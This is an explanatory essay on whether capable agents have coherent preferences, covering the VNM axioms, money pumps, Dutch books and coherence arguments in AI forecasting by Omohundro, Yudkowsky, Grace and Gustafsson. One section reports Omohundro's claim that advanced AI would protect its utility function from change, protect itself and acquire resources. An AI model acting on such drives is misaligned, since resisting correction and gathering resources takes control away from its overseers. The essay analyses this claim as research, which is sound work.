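# Do capable agents have coherent preferences? Exploitability and the axioms of rational choice

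## What are coherent preferences, and what is exploitation?

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and in much of philosophy, of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. An agent, which can be anything that chooses, such as a person or a computer program, gives every possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome. It then multiplies each number by the outcome's probability and takes the option with the highest total. The modern form of the theory comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They derived the numbers from preferences, and showed that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions of consistency chooses as if it were calculating these totals and taking the highest. Preferences that meet those conditions are called coherent.

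Since 2007, predictions about how advanced AI systems will behave have also relied heavily on the claim that an agent with incoherent preferences can lose money, time or anything else it values and get nothing in return, and that a capable agent would not put up with this. The claim combines mathematics about consistency with stories about loss, and the two are easier to judge separately.

### Preferences and lotteries

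An agent prefers A to B, in the sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, if it considers A more desirable or more worthy of choice than B. Many economists instead treat a preference as something they can observe, a disposition to choose. On this view, an agent prefers tea to coffee if it reliably takes tea when both are on offer.

The basic relation is weak preference. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. Strict preference and indifference follow from it by definition:

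- The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not.
- The agent is indifferent between X and Y, written X ∼ Y, when X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X both hold.

Most choices have uncertain results, so the theory defines preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, driving to work is a lottery over arrival times. A certain outcome is also a lottery, in which that outcome has probability 1. The expression pX + (1−p)Z stands for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

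### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions are usually called the VNM axioms. The versions below come from *There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT).

*Completeness* requires that, for all lotteries X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. Someone with complete preferences who has seen two flats likes one at least as much as the other. She can be indifferent between them, but she can't lack a view on how they compare.

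*Transitivity.* For all X, Y and Z, if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. A diner who likes soup at least as much as salad, and salad at least as much as bread, likes soup at least as much as bread.

*Independence.* For all X, Y and Z and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1, if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z. Suppose a woman prefers a weekend in Lisbon to a weekend in Oslo, and she can choose between two raffle tickets. One gives her a one-in-ten chance of the Lisbon weekend, the other gives her the same chance of the Oslo weekend, and both give her a box of chocolates otherwise. She should prefer the Lisbon ticket, because the chocolates are the same on both tickets and give her no reason to change her mind.

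*Continuity.* For all X, Y and Z with X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. For example, a commuter can go by train, which always takes 40 minutes, or by car, which takes 20 minutes on a clear road and 70 in a jam. She drives if jams are rare enough and takes the train if they are common enough. An agent would break the axiom if it refused to drive no matter how small the chance of a jam.

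Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth axiom, Reduction. An agent that satisfies Reduction treats a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as a single lottery, with the probabilities multiplied through. Other writers build this into their definition of a lottery and count four axioms.

### From preferences to a utility scale

The VNM theorem is an equivalence. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, such that for all lotteries X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. The expected utility of a lottery with outcomes O₁, …, Oₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

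EU = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ).

When this correspondence holds, the utility function *represents* the preferences, and a proof that certain axioms guarantee such a function is a representation theorem.

We can work out the commuter's utilities from her choices. We set the utility of her best outcome, arriving in 20 minutes, at 1, and the utility of her worst, arriving in 70 minutes, at 0. To find the utility of a 40-minute journey, we offer her a choice between 40 minutes for certain and a gamble with probability p of 20 minutes and probability 1−p of 70. She takes the gamble when p is close to 1 and refuses it when p is close to 0, and at some value in between she is indifferent. If that value is 0.7, then the utility of 40 minutes is 0.7.

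Now a bus company opens a route on which she has a 0.4 chance of arriving in 20 minutes, a 0.4 chance of 40 minutes and a 0.2 chance of 70. Its expected utility is

0.4 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.68.

The train takes 40 minutes for certain and has a utility of 0.7, so she takes it, even though the bus is faster on average (38 minutes). Her utilities, unlike minutes, measure how she feels about each arrival time and the risks around it.

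The axioms require this choice. She is indifferent between 40 minutes and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of her best outcome, 20 minutes, and a 0.3 chance of her worst, 70 minutes. By independence, replacing the 40-minute outcome in the bus lottery with that gamble makes the lottery neither better nor worse for her. The bus is then equivalent to a 0.4 + 0.4 · 0.7 = 0.68 chance of 20 minutes and a 0.32 chance of 70. By the same substitution, the train is equivalent to a 0.7 chance of 20 minutes and a 0.3 chance of 70. When two gambles have the same two prizes, she prefers the one with the higher chance of the better prize, so she chooses the train. The argument uses completeness to ensure that she can compare any two options, continuity to ensure that a point of indifference exists, independence to justify the substitution, and transitivity to link the comparisons.

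The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so a utility of 0.7 has meaning only relative to the same agent's other utilities. The theorem describes only the agent's choices, not the process that produces them, so the commuter's choices can fit it even if she has never heard of utility.

### Taxi rides, bets and dominated strategies

An agent with circular preferences violates transitivity. The usual illustration is a taxi trip around the San Francisco Bay. In the version in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a passenger in Berkeley would rather be in San Francisco and pays $50 for the ride. In San Francisco she would rather be in San Jose, and in San Jose she would rather be in Berkeley, so she pays $50 for each of those rides too. She is then back in Berkeley with $150 less, and may be willing to repeat the trip. This is a money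 pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off by its own preferences even though each trade is acceptable to the agent when it makes it.

The example works only if the passenger cares about money in an ordinary, consistent way, even though her preferences about places are circular. Otherwise nobody could say that she had lost anything.

It also depends on her not looking ahead. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* analyzes a pump with the same structure at a penny a trade, and the analysis carries over to the taxi. Suppose the passenger knows the three offers in advance and knows what she will want at each stop. She reasons backward from the last offer. In San Jose she would certainly pay to go on to Berkeley, so in San Francisco her real choice is between staying, $50 down, and finishing in Berkeley, $150 down. She prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, so she will stay.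 The first ride therefore gets her to San Francisco for $50, and she takes it. She has made one trip to a city she prefers, and the pump has failed. Schwarz then rearranges the offers so that an agent with circular preferences pays a penny for nothing even with full foresight. Circular preferences are therefore still a liability for an agent that plans, but exploiting them takes a cleverer scheme than the one in the taxi story.

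The same thing can go wrong when no money is involved. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Staying in Berkeley dominates the round trip, since the passenger ends up in the same city either way but keeps her $150 only if she stays. When an agent chooses a dominated strategy and another party gains from that choice, as the taxi driver does, that party has exploited the agent.

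A Dutch book is a related trap for beliefs. It is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a man gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. He values a ticket that pays $10 if it rains at $6, and a ticket that pays $10 if it stays dry at $6 too. A bookmaker sells him both for $12. Exactly one ticket will pay, so he loses $2 whatever the weather. His mistake is that his two probabilities add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Similar books exist against agents who revise their probabilities in the wrong way when they get new evidence.

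A Dutch book concerns an agent's beliefs, while a money pump concerns its preferences. An agent with coherent probabilities can still have cyclic preferences. Writers on AI often use the two terms interchangeably, which makes the case for coherent preferences look stronger than it is, because the well-known mathematical results about Dutch books don't constrain preferences.

### What the theorem leaves out

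The VNM theorem is an equivalence between a set of axioms and a way of describing choices. It includes nothing about loss, trade or exploitation. It implies that no utility function fits the taxi passenger's preferences about the three cities, but it does not imply that she will lose $150. That conclusion also requires a driver, a fare she is willing to pay, and some assumptions about what she foresees.

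To argue from "this agent does not lose things needlessly" to "this agent maximises expected utility", one needs an argument that connects a breach of each axiom to a loss. Philosophers who defend the axioms as requirements of rationality have offered money pumps as such arguments. One can doubt their premises, and Thornley claims that no theorem establishes the connection instead.

In the AI literature, the link goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that systems able to improve themselves would converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work on economics. He explained why he wanted a new derivation in a talk that September, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). The classical proofs start from axioms that one must accept to count as rational, and there is no obvious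 reason why an AI system with a complicated history should obey them. He thought it would be a stronger argument to show that breaking the axioms leaves an agent worse off. He therefore replaced them with what he called vulnerabilities, meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources (space, time, matter or usable energy) with no benefit from the agent's own point of view.

The derivation is in an appendix to the 2007 paper. *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (Smith 2008) summarises the derivation's two main steps. First, an agent with circular preferences loses resources to anyone who offers it a series of trades around the circle. Second, an agent that puts the wrong price on a lottery loses to a bookmaker. Suppose a collector values a painting at $100 and a poster at $20, but will pay $70 for a coin toss between them, which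 should be worth $60 to her. The bookmaker sells her the toss for $70, hands over whichever prize comes up, and buys it back for the $100 or $20 at which she values it. He pays her $60 on average, so his average profit is $10 a round.

The collector's loss is less certain than the taxi passenger's. She may come out $30 ahead in any one round, and her ruin is close to certain only if she plays many times without learning. The example also assumes that she already has a price for everything. Omohundro saw that his theorem required all outcomes to be comparable. In a November 2007 talk, he defended this requirement by arguing that a system may face a choice between any two outcomes and will have to choose, but Thornley rejects this argument.

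*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) brought the argument to a wider audience and drew the conclusions that made it famous, that almost any sufficiently advanced system would protect its utility function from change, protect itself, and acquire resources. By then Omohundro was presenting the link to losses as part of the classical result. In his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he said the basic content of the expected utility theorem is that an agent which does not maximise expected utility is "vulnerable to resource loss with no benefit". His own appendix reaches that conclusion, but von Neumann and Morgenstern did not prove it. A good deal of later writing on AI also conflates the two results.

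### The argument in three steps

Stripped down, the reasoning that later authors took from Omohundro runs like this:

1. An agent whose preferences violate the VNM axioms is exploitable: some series of choices would lead it into a sure loss.
2. Sufficiently capable agents are not exploitable.
3. So sufficiently capable agents have coherent preferences, and will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

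The conclusion follows if "exploitable" means the same thing in both premises, but it could mean two things. An agent is exploitable in principle if some possible series of offers would lead it to a sure loss. It is exploitable in practice if someone or something it will actually meet can find and make such a series of offers.

A money pump shows only that an agent could be exploited, whereas most of the forces that make agents more capable act on weaknesses that are actually being exploited. Omohundro's example is a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Natural selection had not removed this flaw because the bird's ancestors did not live among shiny bumpers. Market competition also puts pressure only on the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting, as he acknowledged in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He expected self-improving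 AI to be different because it would inspect its own design for every vulnerability, including those that nobody had yet exploited, and remove them if doing so did not take too many resources.

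## Why might capable agents look coherent to outside observers?

Omohundro expected a self-improving system to find its weaknesses by inspecting its own design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, made a claim that depends less on how the system works. In the Arbital article with the taxi ride, he argued about what people watching a highly capable agent should expect to see. His reasoning goes like this:

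1. An agent with incoherent preferences or beliefs will, in some circumstances, do things that leave it plainly worse off.
2. Strong and general optimisation pressure removes behaviour that is plainly worse than an alternative, if the alternative is cheap to find.
3. If humans can predict an incoherence in advance, it is cheap to find.
4. So humans should not expect to predict any particular large incoherence in a sufficiently optimised agent.

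Optimisation pressure means any process, such as training, selection or self-correction, that removes worse-performing behaviour. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the core of the argument: "if we could notice these failures, so could the agent."

This conclusion is only about the limits of what an observer can forecast, and it leaves open what the agent is like inside. Yudkowsky also accepted that perfect coherence takes more computation than any real agent can perform.

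### From incoherence to a visible loss

The taxi ride example shows how circular preferences can lead to a loss. Yudkowsky showed the same for violations of the independence axiom, using a simplified form of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million.

No utility function fits a person who makes both choices. Set the utility of winning nothing at 0. Taking the certain million then requires

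u($1m) > 0.9 · u($5m),

while preferring the 9% chance requires 0.09 · u($5m) > 0.1 · u($1m), which is the same as

u($1m) < 0.9 · u($5m).

Yudkowsky imagined extracting money from such a person with a switch and two ten-sided dice, which together give a number from 00 to 99. With the switch at A, she wins $1 million on 90 to 99. With the switch at B, she wins $5 million on 91 to 99. She prefers B, so she pays a penny to move the switch from A to B before the roll. If the first die, which gives the tens digit, comes up 9, A now gives her a certain $1 million and B a 90% chance of $5 million. She prefers the certain million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. If the first die shows anything else, she wins nothing at either setting. Either way, she ends up with what A would have paid her, less a penny or two. Like the taxi passenger, she could have avoided the loss by looking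 ahead.

### What optimisation removes

An agent can become more coherent as a by-product of removing particular losses, even if the process that removes them doesn't aim at rationality. A passenger who is $150 down may notice that she is wasting money. Programmers have a reason to correct a system that spends their money on circular taxi rides. Reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, would favour a system that kept the fare, and so would natural selection if the fare were food.

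But a visible loss can persist if nobody who sees it can stop it. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* points out that a company's share price often jumps as soon as the company fires a chief executive or drops some other policy that investors had recognised as a mistake for years. The investors could see the error but had no way to profit by correcting it. Yudkowsky used the example to argue that corporations are not superintelligent.

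The same article gives the reasoning for the claim that predictable errors are easy to find. Yudkowsky called an agent efficient, relative to an observer, if it never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict. A superintelligent system would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But if humans could work out that its estimate would be 10% too high, the system could follow the same reasoning and lower the estimate. Prices in heavily traded share markets already behave somewhat like this. They can be badly wrong and sometimes correct sharply, but people can't reliably predict the direction of a big correction a month ahead.

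A reader's comment below the article turns this into a short proof. The proof assumes that the system corrects every bias it knows about, and that it is better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors. Humans then can't predict any error that remains, because the system would already have predicted and corrected it. The proof depends mostly on the second assumption. It fails for a system that is worse than people at predicting its own errors, and a system could be like that even if it were better than they are at physics, programming and chess.

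### The theorem and the lemma

Yudkowsky himself gives a mathematical example of an incoherence that optimisation can't fully remove. Probability theory forbids giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Suppose A is a theorem and B is a lemma, an intermediate result that helps to prove it. Someone asks an agent how likely A is, and later how likely it is that A and B are both true. The mention of B shows the agent how a proof might go, so its second answer is higher than its first.

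For example, suppose an agent in a hurry has to estimate the probability that 4,294,967,297 is not prime. It knows that about one in eleven odd numbers of that size is prime, so it answers 0.91. Then someone asks for the probability that the number is not prime and is divisible by 641. The agent does the division, finds no remainder, and answers 0.99 or more.

The agent never holds both opinions at the same time. After the division it would raise its probability for A too, so its beliefs are consistent with each other both before and after the question. Only an observer who compares the two answers, and knows that the agent received no outside evidence between them, can see the violation. More computing power doesn't eliminate the problem, since there will always be harder theorems.

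Yudkowsky considered two ways to keep his thesis despite this example. The first is that optimised agents may obey, as far as any human can tell, some version of probability theory for agents with limited computation that covers their uncertainty about mathematics. He found this plausible but admitted that nobody had specified that version, though formal theories of bounded coherence try to. The second is that humans will not be able to predict where a large violation will occur. He advised basing any practical conclusions on the second claim.

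A person can still lead the agent into an incoherence that she has predicted. She multiplies two secret prime numbers of 400 digits each and shows the agent only the product. No known method would let an ordinary computer recover the factors in a reasonable time. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so the agent gives a probability of about 0.25 that the smaller factor ends in 7. She then writes down the two factors and asks how likely it is that the smaller factor ends in 7 and that these are the factors. The agent can check them with one multiplication, so its answer jumps to nearly 1. She knew it would, because she had chosen a smaller prime ending in 7. Yudkowsky could reply that her second question reveals information that she had and the agent lacked, and that the agent loses nothing unless it bets against her. Both points are fair, but they narrow the claim to incoherences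 that humans can predict without private knowledge and that cause the agent a loss.

### Where the argument could fail

One of the loopholes that Yudkowsky named is that some incoherence may do an agent no harm, so removing it is not worth even a little computing power. For example, a program might give slightly different odds on a coin toss depending on how someone words the question, but never have to act on the answer. A human could predict the discrepancy but could not use it to make the program waste resources or accept a worse outcome. The philosopher Adam Bales has since argued that even full immunity to exploitation may not be worth what an agent would have to give up for it.

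A training process could also produce a very capable agent but fail to remove one kind of incoherence. Training on hour-long tasks, for example, would not penalise an agent for reversing its plans every month. The flaw would persist only if the agent also missed or tolerated it when later trying to improve itself.

There might also be an undiscovered theory of choice that is better than expected utility, and agents that followed it would break the axioms for good reason. Yudkowsky pointed out that what matters is whether such a theory exists in principle, and that humans have not been around long enough to rule it out. He added that this possibility would not help an observer much in predicting a specific incoherence, because the observer would have to know the theory, and the theory would have to lead to something like the circular taxi ride. He also thought it very likely that some possible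 minds escape his argument altogether.

The last exception is a system that is powerful without being highly optimised. Yudkowsky gave two reasons to think this unlikely in Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*. First, the practical ways to build an agent powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival tend to involve strong, general optimisation. Second, an agent that powerful would optimise itself. Either process would be enough to make the agent highly optimised, so an exception must avoid both. His example is a system that people build by applying a lot of computing power to known algorithms, and then prevent from modifying itself or creating other agents. He expected the prevention to be the harder part.

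Participants in a later online debate reported that Yudkowsky had given this premise a probability of 75%. The figure does not appear in Yudkowsky and alexei's December 2015 text or in Yudkowsky and Bagiński's lightly edited version of November 2025, which keeps the premise. The likeliest explanation is that the number was a vote on Arbital, where readers could record how probable they thought a claim was. Paul Christiano (2015), another AI safety researcher, wrote there that December that he was surprised by voters' confidence in a different claim. If the 75% is genuine, Yudkowsky thought there was a one-in-four chance that a relevant powerful agent would fall outside his argument.

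It is hard to know what the number measures, though, because Yudkowsky gave no scale for how strong or how general the pressure has to be. A standard algorithm for finding the shortest route on a map is highly optimised for that job, yet he counted a powerful system made from known algorithms as an exception to his premise. He advised that forecasts about advanced AI should not depict it making specific, visible blunders of this kind, but that a plan for building AI safely should not depend on its being coherent.

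### Unpredictable errors are still errors

People often infer from this argument that we should model the agent as coherent, but its conclusion is only that we cannot predict a specific incoherence. Yudkowsky noted that this final step is implicit. He knew of no relevant case in which it would fail, but accepted that such a case would be another hole in the argument.

Chess shows how large the step is. A club player watching a grandmaster can't name her next mistake. Suppose that she blunders, on average, once in 40 moves. For any given move, his best forecast is that she will not blunder, and he will be right 97.5% of the time. If her blunders are independent of one another, the chance of at least one in a 40-move game is

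1 − 0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If an observer combines his 40 forecasts of a player's moves into a model in which she never blunders, he will be wrong about most of her games. He may know her error rate precisely and still be unable to predict when she will next make an error. An engineer who needs a system to run for a year without a serious lapse is in the same position, and the error rate matters more to her than the forecast for any one decision.

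Yudkowsky gave a similar caution on Arbital, writing that even chess programs far stronger than any human still made some moves that looked like mistakes and were. An ordinary person should nevertheless treat such a program as efficient, because they won't be able to recognise any mistakes it makes. The program can still be inefficient relative to a grandmaster with hours to study the board.

An agent sometimes looks coherent because the observer knows too little about it to predict its inconsistencies. A man on a train can't name any inconsistency in the preferences of the stranger sitting opposite, but that is almost no evidence that she has none, since he couldn't name them even if she did. There is much stronger evidence of coherence when people who understand an agent well have searched hard for inconsistencies and found none.

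To model an agent as coherent, an observer also has to say what it wants. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes watching the chess champion Garry Kasparov play. He can't foresee Kasparov's moves, but he can foresee the result, because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and believes he is strong enough to achieve it. He could not infer Kasparov's goal or strength merely from seeing no mistakes. Since some utility function can be made to fit any behaviour, assuming only that an agent is coherent does little to narrow down what it will do next.

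The inference from capability to apparent coherence is easiest to defend as a rule for criticising forecasts. Suppose someone predicts that an AI system built to make paperclips will follow a certain plan, and a critic finds, after five minutes' thought, another plan that would make more. Then either the system will not follow the first plan, or one of the two plans has been misjudged. This reasoning assumes only that the system is at least as good as the critic at finding the better plan. It does not require the system's preferences to be coherent in every situation, including those nobody has thought about. Omohundro's prediction that advanced systems will protect their utility functions from change requires a stronger assumption, that these systems have utility functions.

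### A force towards coherence

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended the weaker claim that an agent's incoherence gives someone an incentive to reduce it. The incentive can work in three ways. The agent may reform its own preferences, its makers or a selection process that rewards success may produce more coherent agents, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Grace worked through the first case and expected the other two to be similar, though she had not examined them closely.

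Her claim does not depend on how behaviour looks from outside. She imagined an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week instead of $5 and can't attend the classes. An observer could suppose that the program wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs those aims differently in different comparisons, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

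The incentive therefore depends on what happens inside the agent, which an observer may not see. Grace compared two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are parked for now, but the second couple is much more likely to drive off.

Grace also guessed how reform would change an agent's preferences. An agent might have no settled price for red balls and be indifferent to buying one at anything from ten to fifteen blue balls. She thought it would more likely settle on a price of twelve than develop an elaborate taste that made all its past trades consistent. If so, reform would leave the agent wanting roughly what it wanted before and wasting less in pursuit of it. She presented this as a plausible hypothesis, not a result.

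AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a companion article written mainly by her, lists what must be true for the incentive to change an agent from within. The agent must be able to detect its incoherence and alter its own preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough for the agent to give the problem priority, and the prospect of loss must move it towards coherence.

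The requirement about motivation is less trivial than it looks. Suppose an agent will swap $2 for an apple and an apple for $1, so that the two trades together turn $2 into $1. The agent could conclude that its trading is faulty, or it could reason that $1 must be as good as $2, since it approved of both trades, and carry on. Grace herself doubted that a genuinely incoherent creature must want to reform by its own standards, but she guessed that most do in practice.

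The strength of the incentive is unclear and probably differs between the three routes. *Agency and Coherence* suggests that systems trained in isolation by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network step by step, face some pressure towards coherence, but less than they would among scheming, coherent rivals. AI Impacts acknowledged that the pressure might often be too weak to matter. Grace observed that humans have faced it for hundreds of thousands of years and still fall into the Allais pattern. She was wary of reading much into that, because well-designed computers have quickly matched abilities that took humans that long to acquire, and because the strength of the pressure depends partly on how hard it is for an agent to change.

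## Which axioms does the threat of exploitation support?

Pressure to avoid losses can only correct preferences that lead to losses. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) set out to show that violating any of the four axioms leads to a loss. His standard is strict. The agent must end up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knows every offer in advance and nobody can exploit her by knowing something she doesn't. He claims to meet this standard for completeness, transitivity and independence, and to nearly meet it for continuity. His money pump against incomplete preferences raises problems of its own, so the arguments below concern an agent who can compare any two options.

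### Transitivity

The first money pump was published in 1955, and Gustafsson retells it as a story about a dean. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, because the higher title is worth more to her than the extra $500. For the same reason, she prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because the extra $1,000 is worth more to her than the higher title.

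Suppose the dean lets her swap the full professorship for the assistant post, and then the assistant post for the associate one, but charges her $20 to swap back to the full professorship. Like the taxi passenger, she can avoid the charge by looking ahead. She makes the first swap and refuses the second.

Gustafsson and his colleague Wlodek Rabinowicz rearranged the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The candidate again starts with the full professorship, and the dean tells her everything he is going to offer:

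1. *First choice.* She can pay $20 and keep the full professorship, with no further offers, or refuse and go on to the second choice.
2. *Second choice.* She can swap the full professorship for the associate post, which ends the matter, or refuse and go on to the third choice.
3. *Third choice.* She can swap the full professorship for the assistant post, or refuse and keep the full professorship.

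If she refuses all three offers, she keeps the full professorship without paying. But she reasons backward from the third choice, where she would take the assistant post. At the second choice, she would therefore take the associate post over the assistant post. So her first choice is between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post. She prefers the professorship even at that price, so she pays. The dean collects $20 for not making offers that she would have accepted. If her preferences stay the same when every option improves by a penny, Gustafsson can add rounds until she pays more than $1 million.

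This reasoning from the last choice to the first, called backward induction, has a well-known weakness. It usually requires the agent to trust that she would choose sensibly even at a point she could reach only by making a mistake, and someone who has just made a mistake has less reason for that trust. The order of the dean's offers avoids this problem because each choice that backward induction recommends ends the game. Suppose the candidate could reach the third choice without making a mistake. She would still choose sensibly there and take the assistant post, so refusing the associate post a moment earlier was a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose she could reach the second choice without a mistake. She would take the associate post there, so refusing to pay the $20 at the start was a mistake, which is again a contradiction. Her only sensible move is therefore to pay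 at the start.

The argument needs two further assumptions. First, she must prefer the full professorship to the associate post by some margin, so that there is a fee small enough for her to pay. Second, what she should do at any point must depend only on what can still happen. Gustafsson calls the second assumption Decision-Tree Separability, and much of the dispute about independence is over whether to accept it.

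One defence of circular preferences accepts that the agent has foresight but adds a rule. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended this rule, self-regulation, which tells an agent to avoid, where she can, any step that may lead to a result she would have rejected in a single choice among all the results. The candidate would have rejected the full professorship at a price of $20, because the same post was available for free. So she refuses to pay, takes the associate post at the second choice and loses no money. Gustafsson answers that the reasoning above still shows that she is irrational. Ahmed replies that she nevertheless avoids exploitation. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, but it matters a great deal for forecasting how capable agents will behave.

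Gustafsson has another scheme that works even against self-regulation. A draw will give the candidate one of the three contracts, each with probability 1/3. The dean will then offer her, for $40, the contract she prefers to the one she drew. Suppose her preferences are strong enough that she will always accept. Her chance of ending up with each contract will still be 1/3, but she will be $40 poorer. She would therefore pay $20 before the draw to cancel the later offer. Self-regulation can't help her, because she can only end up $20 or $40 poorer, and she would have rejected both results at the outset.

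Preferences can also break transitivity without forming a strict circle. Someone who can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in her coffee, or between two and three, may be indifferent within each pair and still prefer three lumps to one. The dean's scheme does not work on her directly. But three gambles on a coloured spinner turn her preferences into a circle:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
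|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble 2 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
| Gamble 3 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

On red and on green, she does not care whether she holds gamble 1 or gamble 2. On blue, gamble 1 gives her three lumps and gamble 2 gives her one, so she prefers gamble 1. By the same reasoning, she prefers gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. This reasoning uses a new assumption, that she prefers a gamble that is at least as good as another on every colour and better on one.

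Gustafsson's argument requires only that these schemes be possible. In his view, whether a person's preferences are rational can't depend on whether she happens to meet such a dean, and he says he is not trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful. His argument therefore supports only the claim that an agent with intransitive preferences can be exploited in principle.

### Independence

The Allais preferences violate the independence axiom. In Arbital's example, a woman has a 10% chance of winning $1 million if a switch is set to A, and a 9% chance of winning $5 million if it is set to B. She pays a cent to move the switch from A to B. If the first die then comes up 9, the choice becomes $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, and she pays another cent to move the switch back to A.

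Whether she falls for this depends on how she handles a series of choices:

- A *naive* chooser picks the plan whose result she now likes best, and does not ask whether she will stick to it.
- A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want at each later point, takes that as given, and picks the best result she can actually reach.
- A *resolute* chooser picks the plan she now likes best and carries it out, even if she would later prefer to depart from it.

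The naive chooser plans to move the switch to B and leave it there. She pays the first cent, and if the die shows 9, she changes her mind and pays the second. The sophisticated chooser foresees that she would move the switch back and that the first cent would buy her nothing, so she leaves the switch at A. The resolute chooser pays the first cent, refuses to pay the second whatever the die shows, and gets the 9% chance of $5 million that she wanted.

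Gustafsson has a different pump for the sophisticated chooser, which works with the same numbers as the switch example. This time she starts at B. Before the roll she can pay one cent to lock the switch. If she leaves it unlocked and the first die shows 9, she may move it to A for free. She knows she would, because she would then prefer the certain million. Leaving the switch unlocked therefore gives her, in effect, a 10% chance of $1 million. She prefers a 9% chance of $5 million, even after paying a cent, so she locks the switch. Whatever the dice show, she ends up a cent worse off than if she had left it unlocked and never moved it.

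| | Switch starts at A, each move costs a cent | Switch starts at B, locking costs a cent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Gets the 10% chance of $1 million, less one or two cents | Gets the 10% chance of $1 million, pays nothing |
| Sophisticated | Keeps the 10% chance of $1 million, pays nothing | Keeps the 9% chance of $5 million, less one cent |
| Resolute | Gets the 9% chance of $5 million for one cent | Keeps the 9% chance of $5 million, pays nothing |

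The chooser who looks ahead avoids the first scheme but is vulnerable to the second. The naive chooser avoids a sure loss in the second scheme, but ends up with a gamble that she liked less at the outset. Only the resolute chooser gets her favourite gamble both times without paying more than she has to.

The full Allais paradox has a slightly different structure. Many people choose $1 million for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. To exploit a sophisticated chooser with these preferences, Gustafsson adds a fair coin. On heads she will hold the 11% chance of $1 million, and on tails the three-outcome gamble. After the toss, an exploiter will offer to swap her gamble for the alternative she prefers, for a couple of cents, and she will accept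 whichever way the coin lands.

Before the toss, she has a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without these exchanges. Their only effect would be to cost her two cents, so she pays one cent in advance to prevent them.

Both of these pumps rely on outright reversals, in which the agent's preference changes direction. The independence axiom in the VNM theorem is stricter. An agent also violates it if she prefers X to Y but is indifferent between a one-in-ten chance of X and a one-in-ten chance of Y, with the same consolation prize if she loses. Gustafsson makes X slightly worse, by so little that she still prefers it to Y. She now prefers the chance of Y to the chance of the worsened X, so her preference has reversed and the pump applies. This step uses transitivity, and his proof that the axiom holds in every case also uses completeness.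 Anyone who rejects his argument for completeness can therefore reject his full defence of transitivity and independence, but his results against strict circles and outright reversals would still hold.

### The case for resolute choice

Edward McClennen, the philosopher most closely associated with resolute choice, defended it on practical grounds in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He argued that an agent who can carry out a plan does better, by her initial preferences, than one who must work around her own later changes of mind. With the switch at B, the sophisticated chooser pays a cent for what the resolute chooser gets for free, and it would be strange if the method that wastes money were the rational one.

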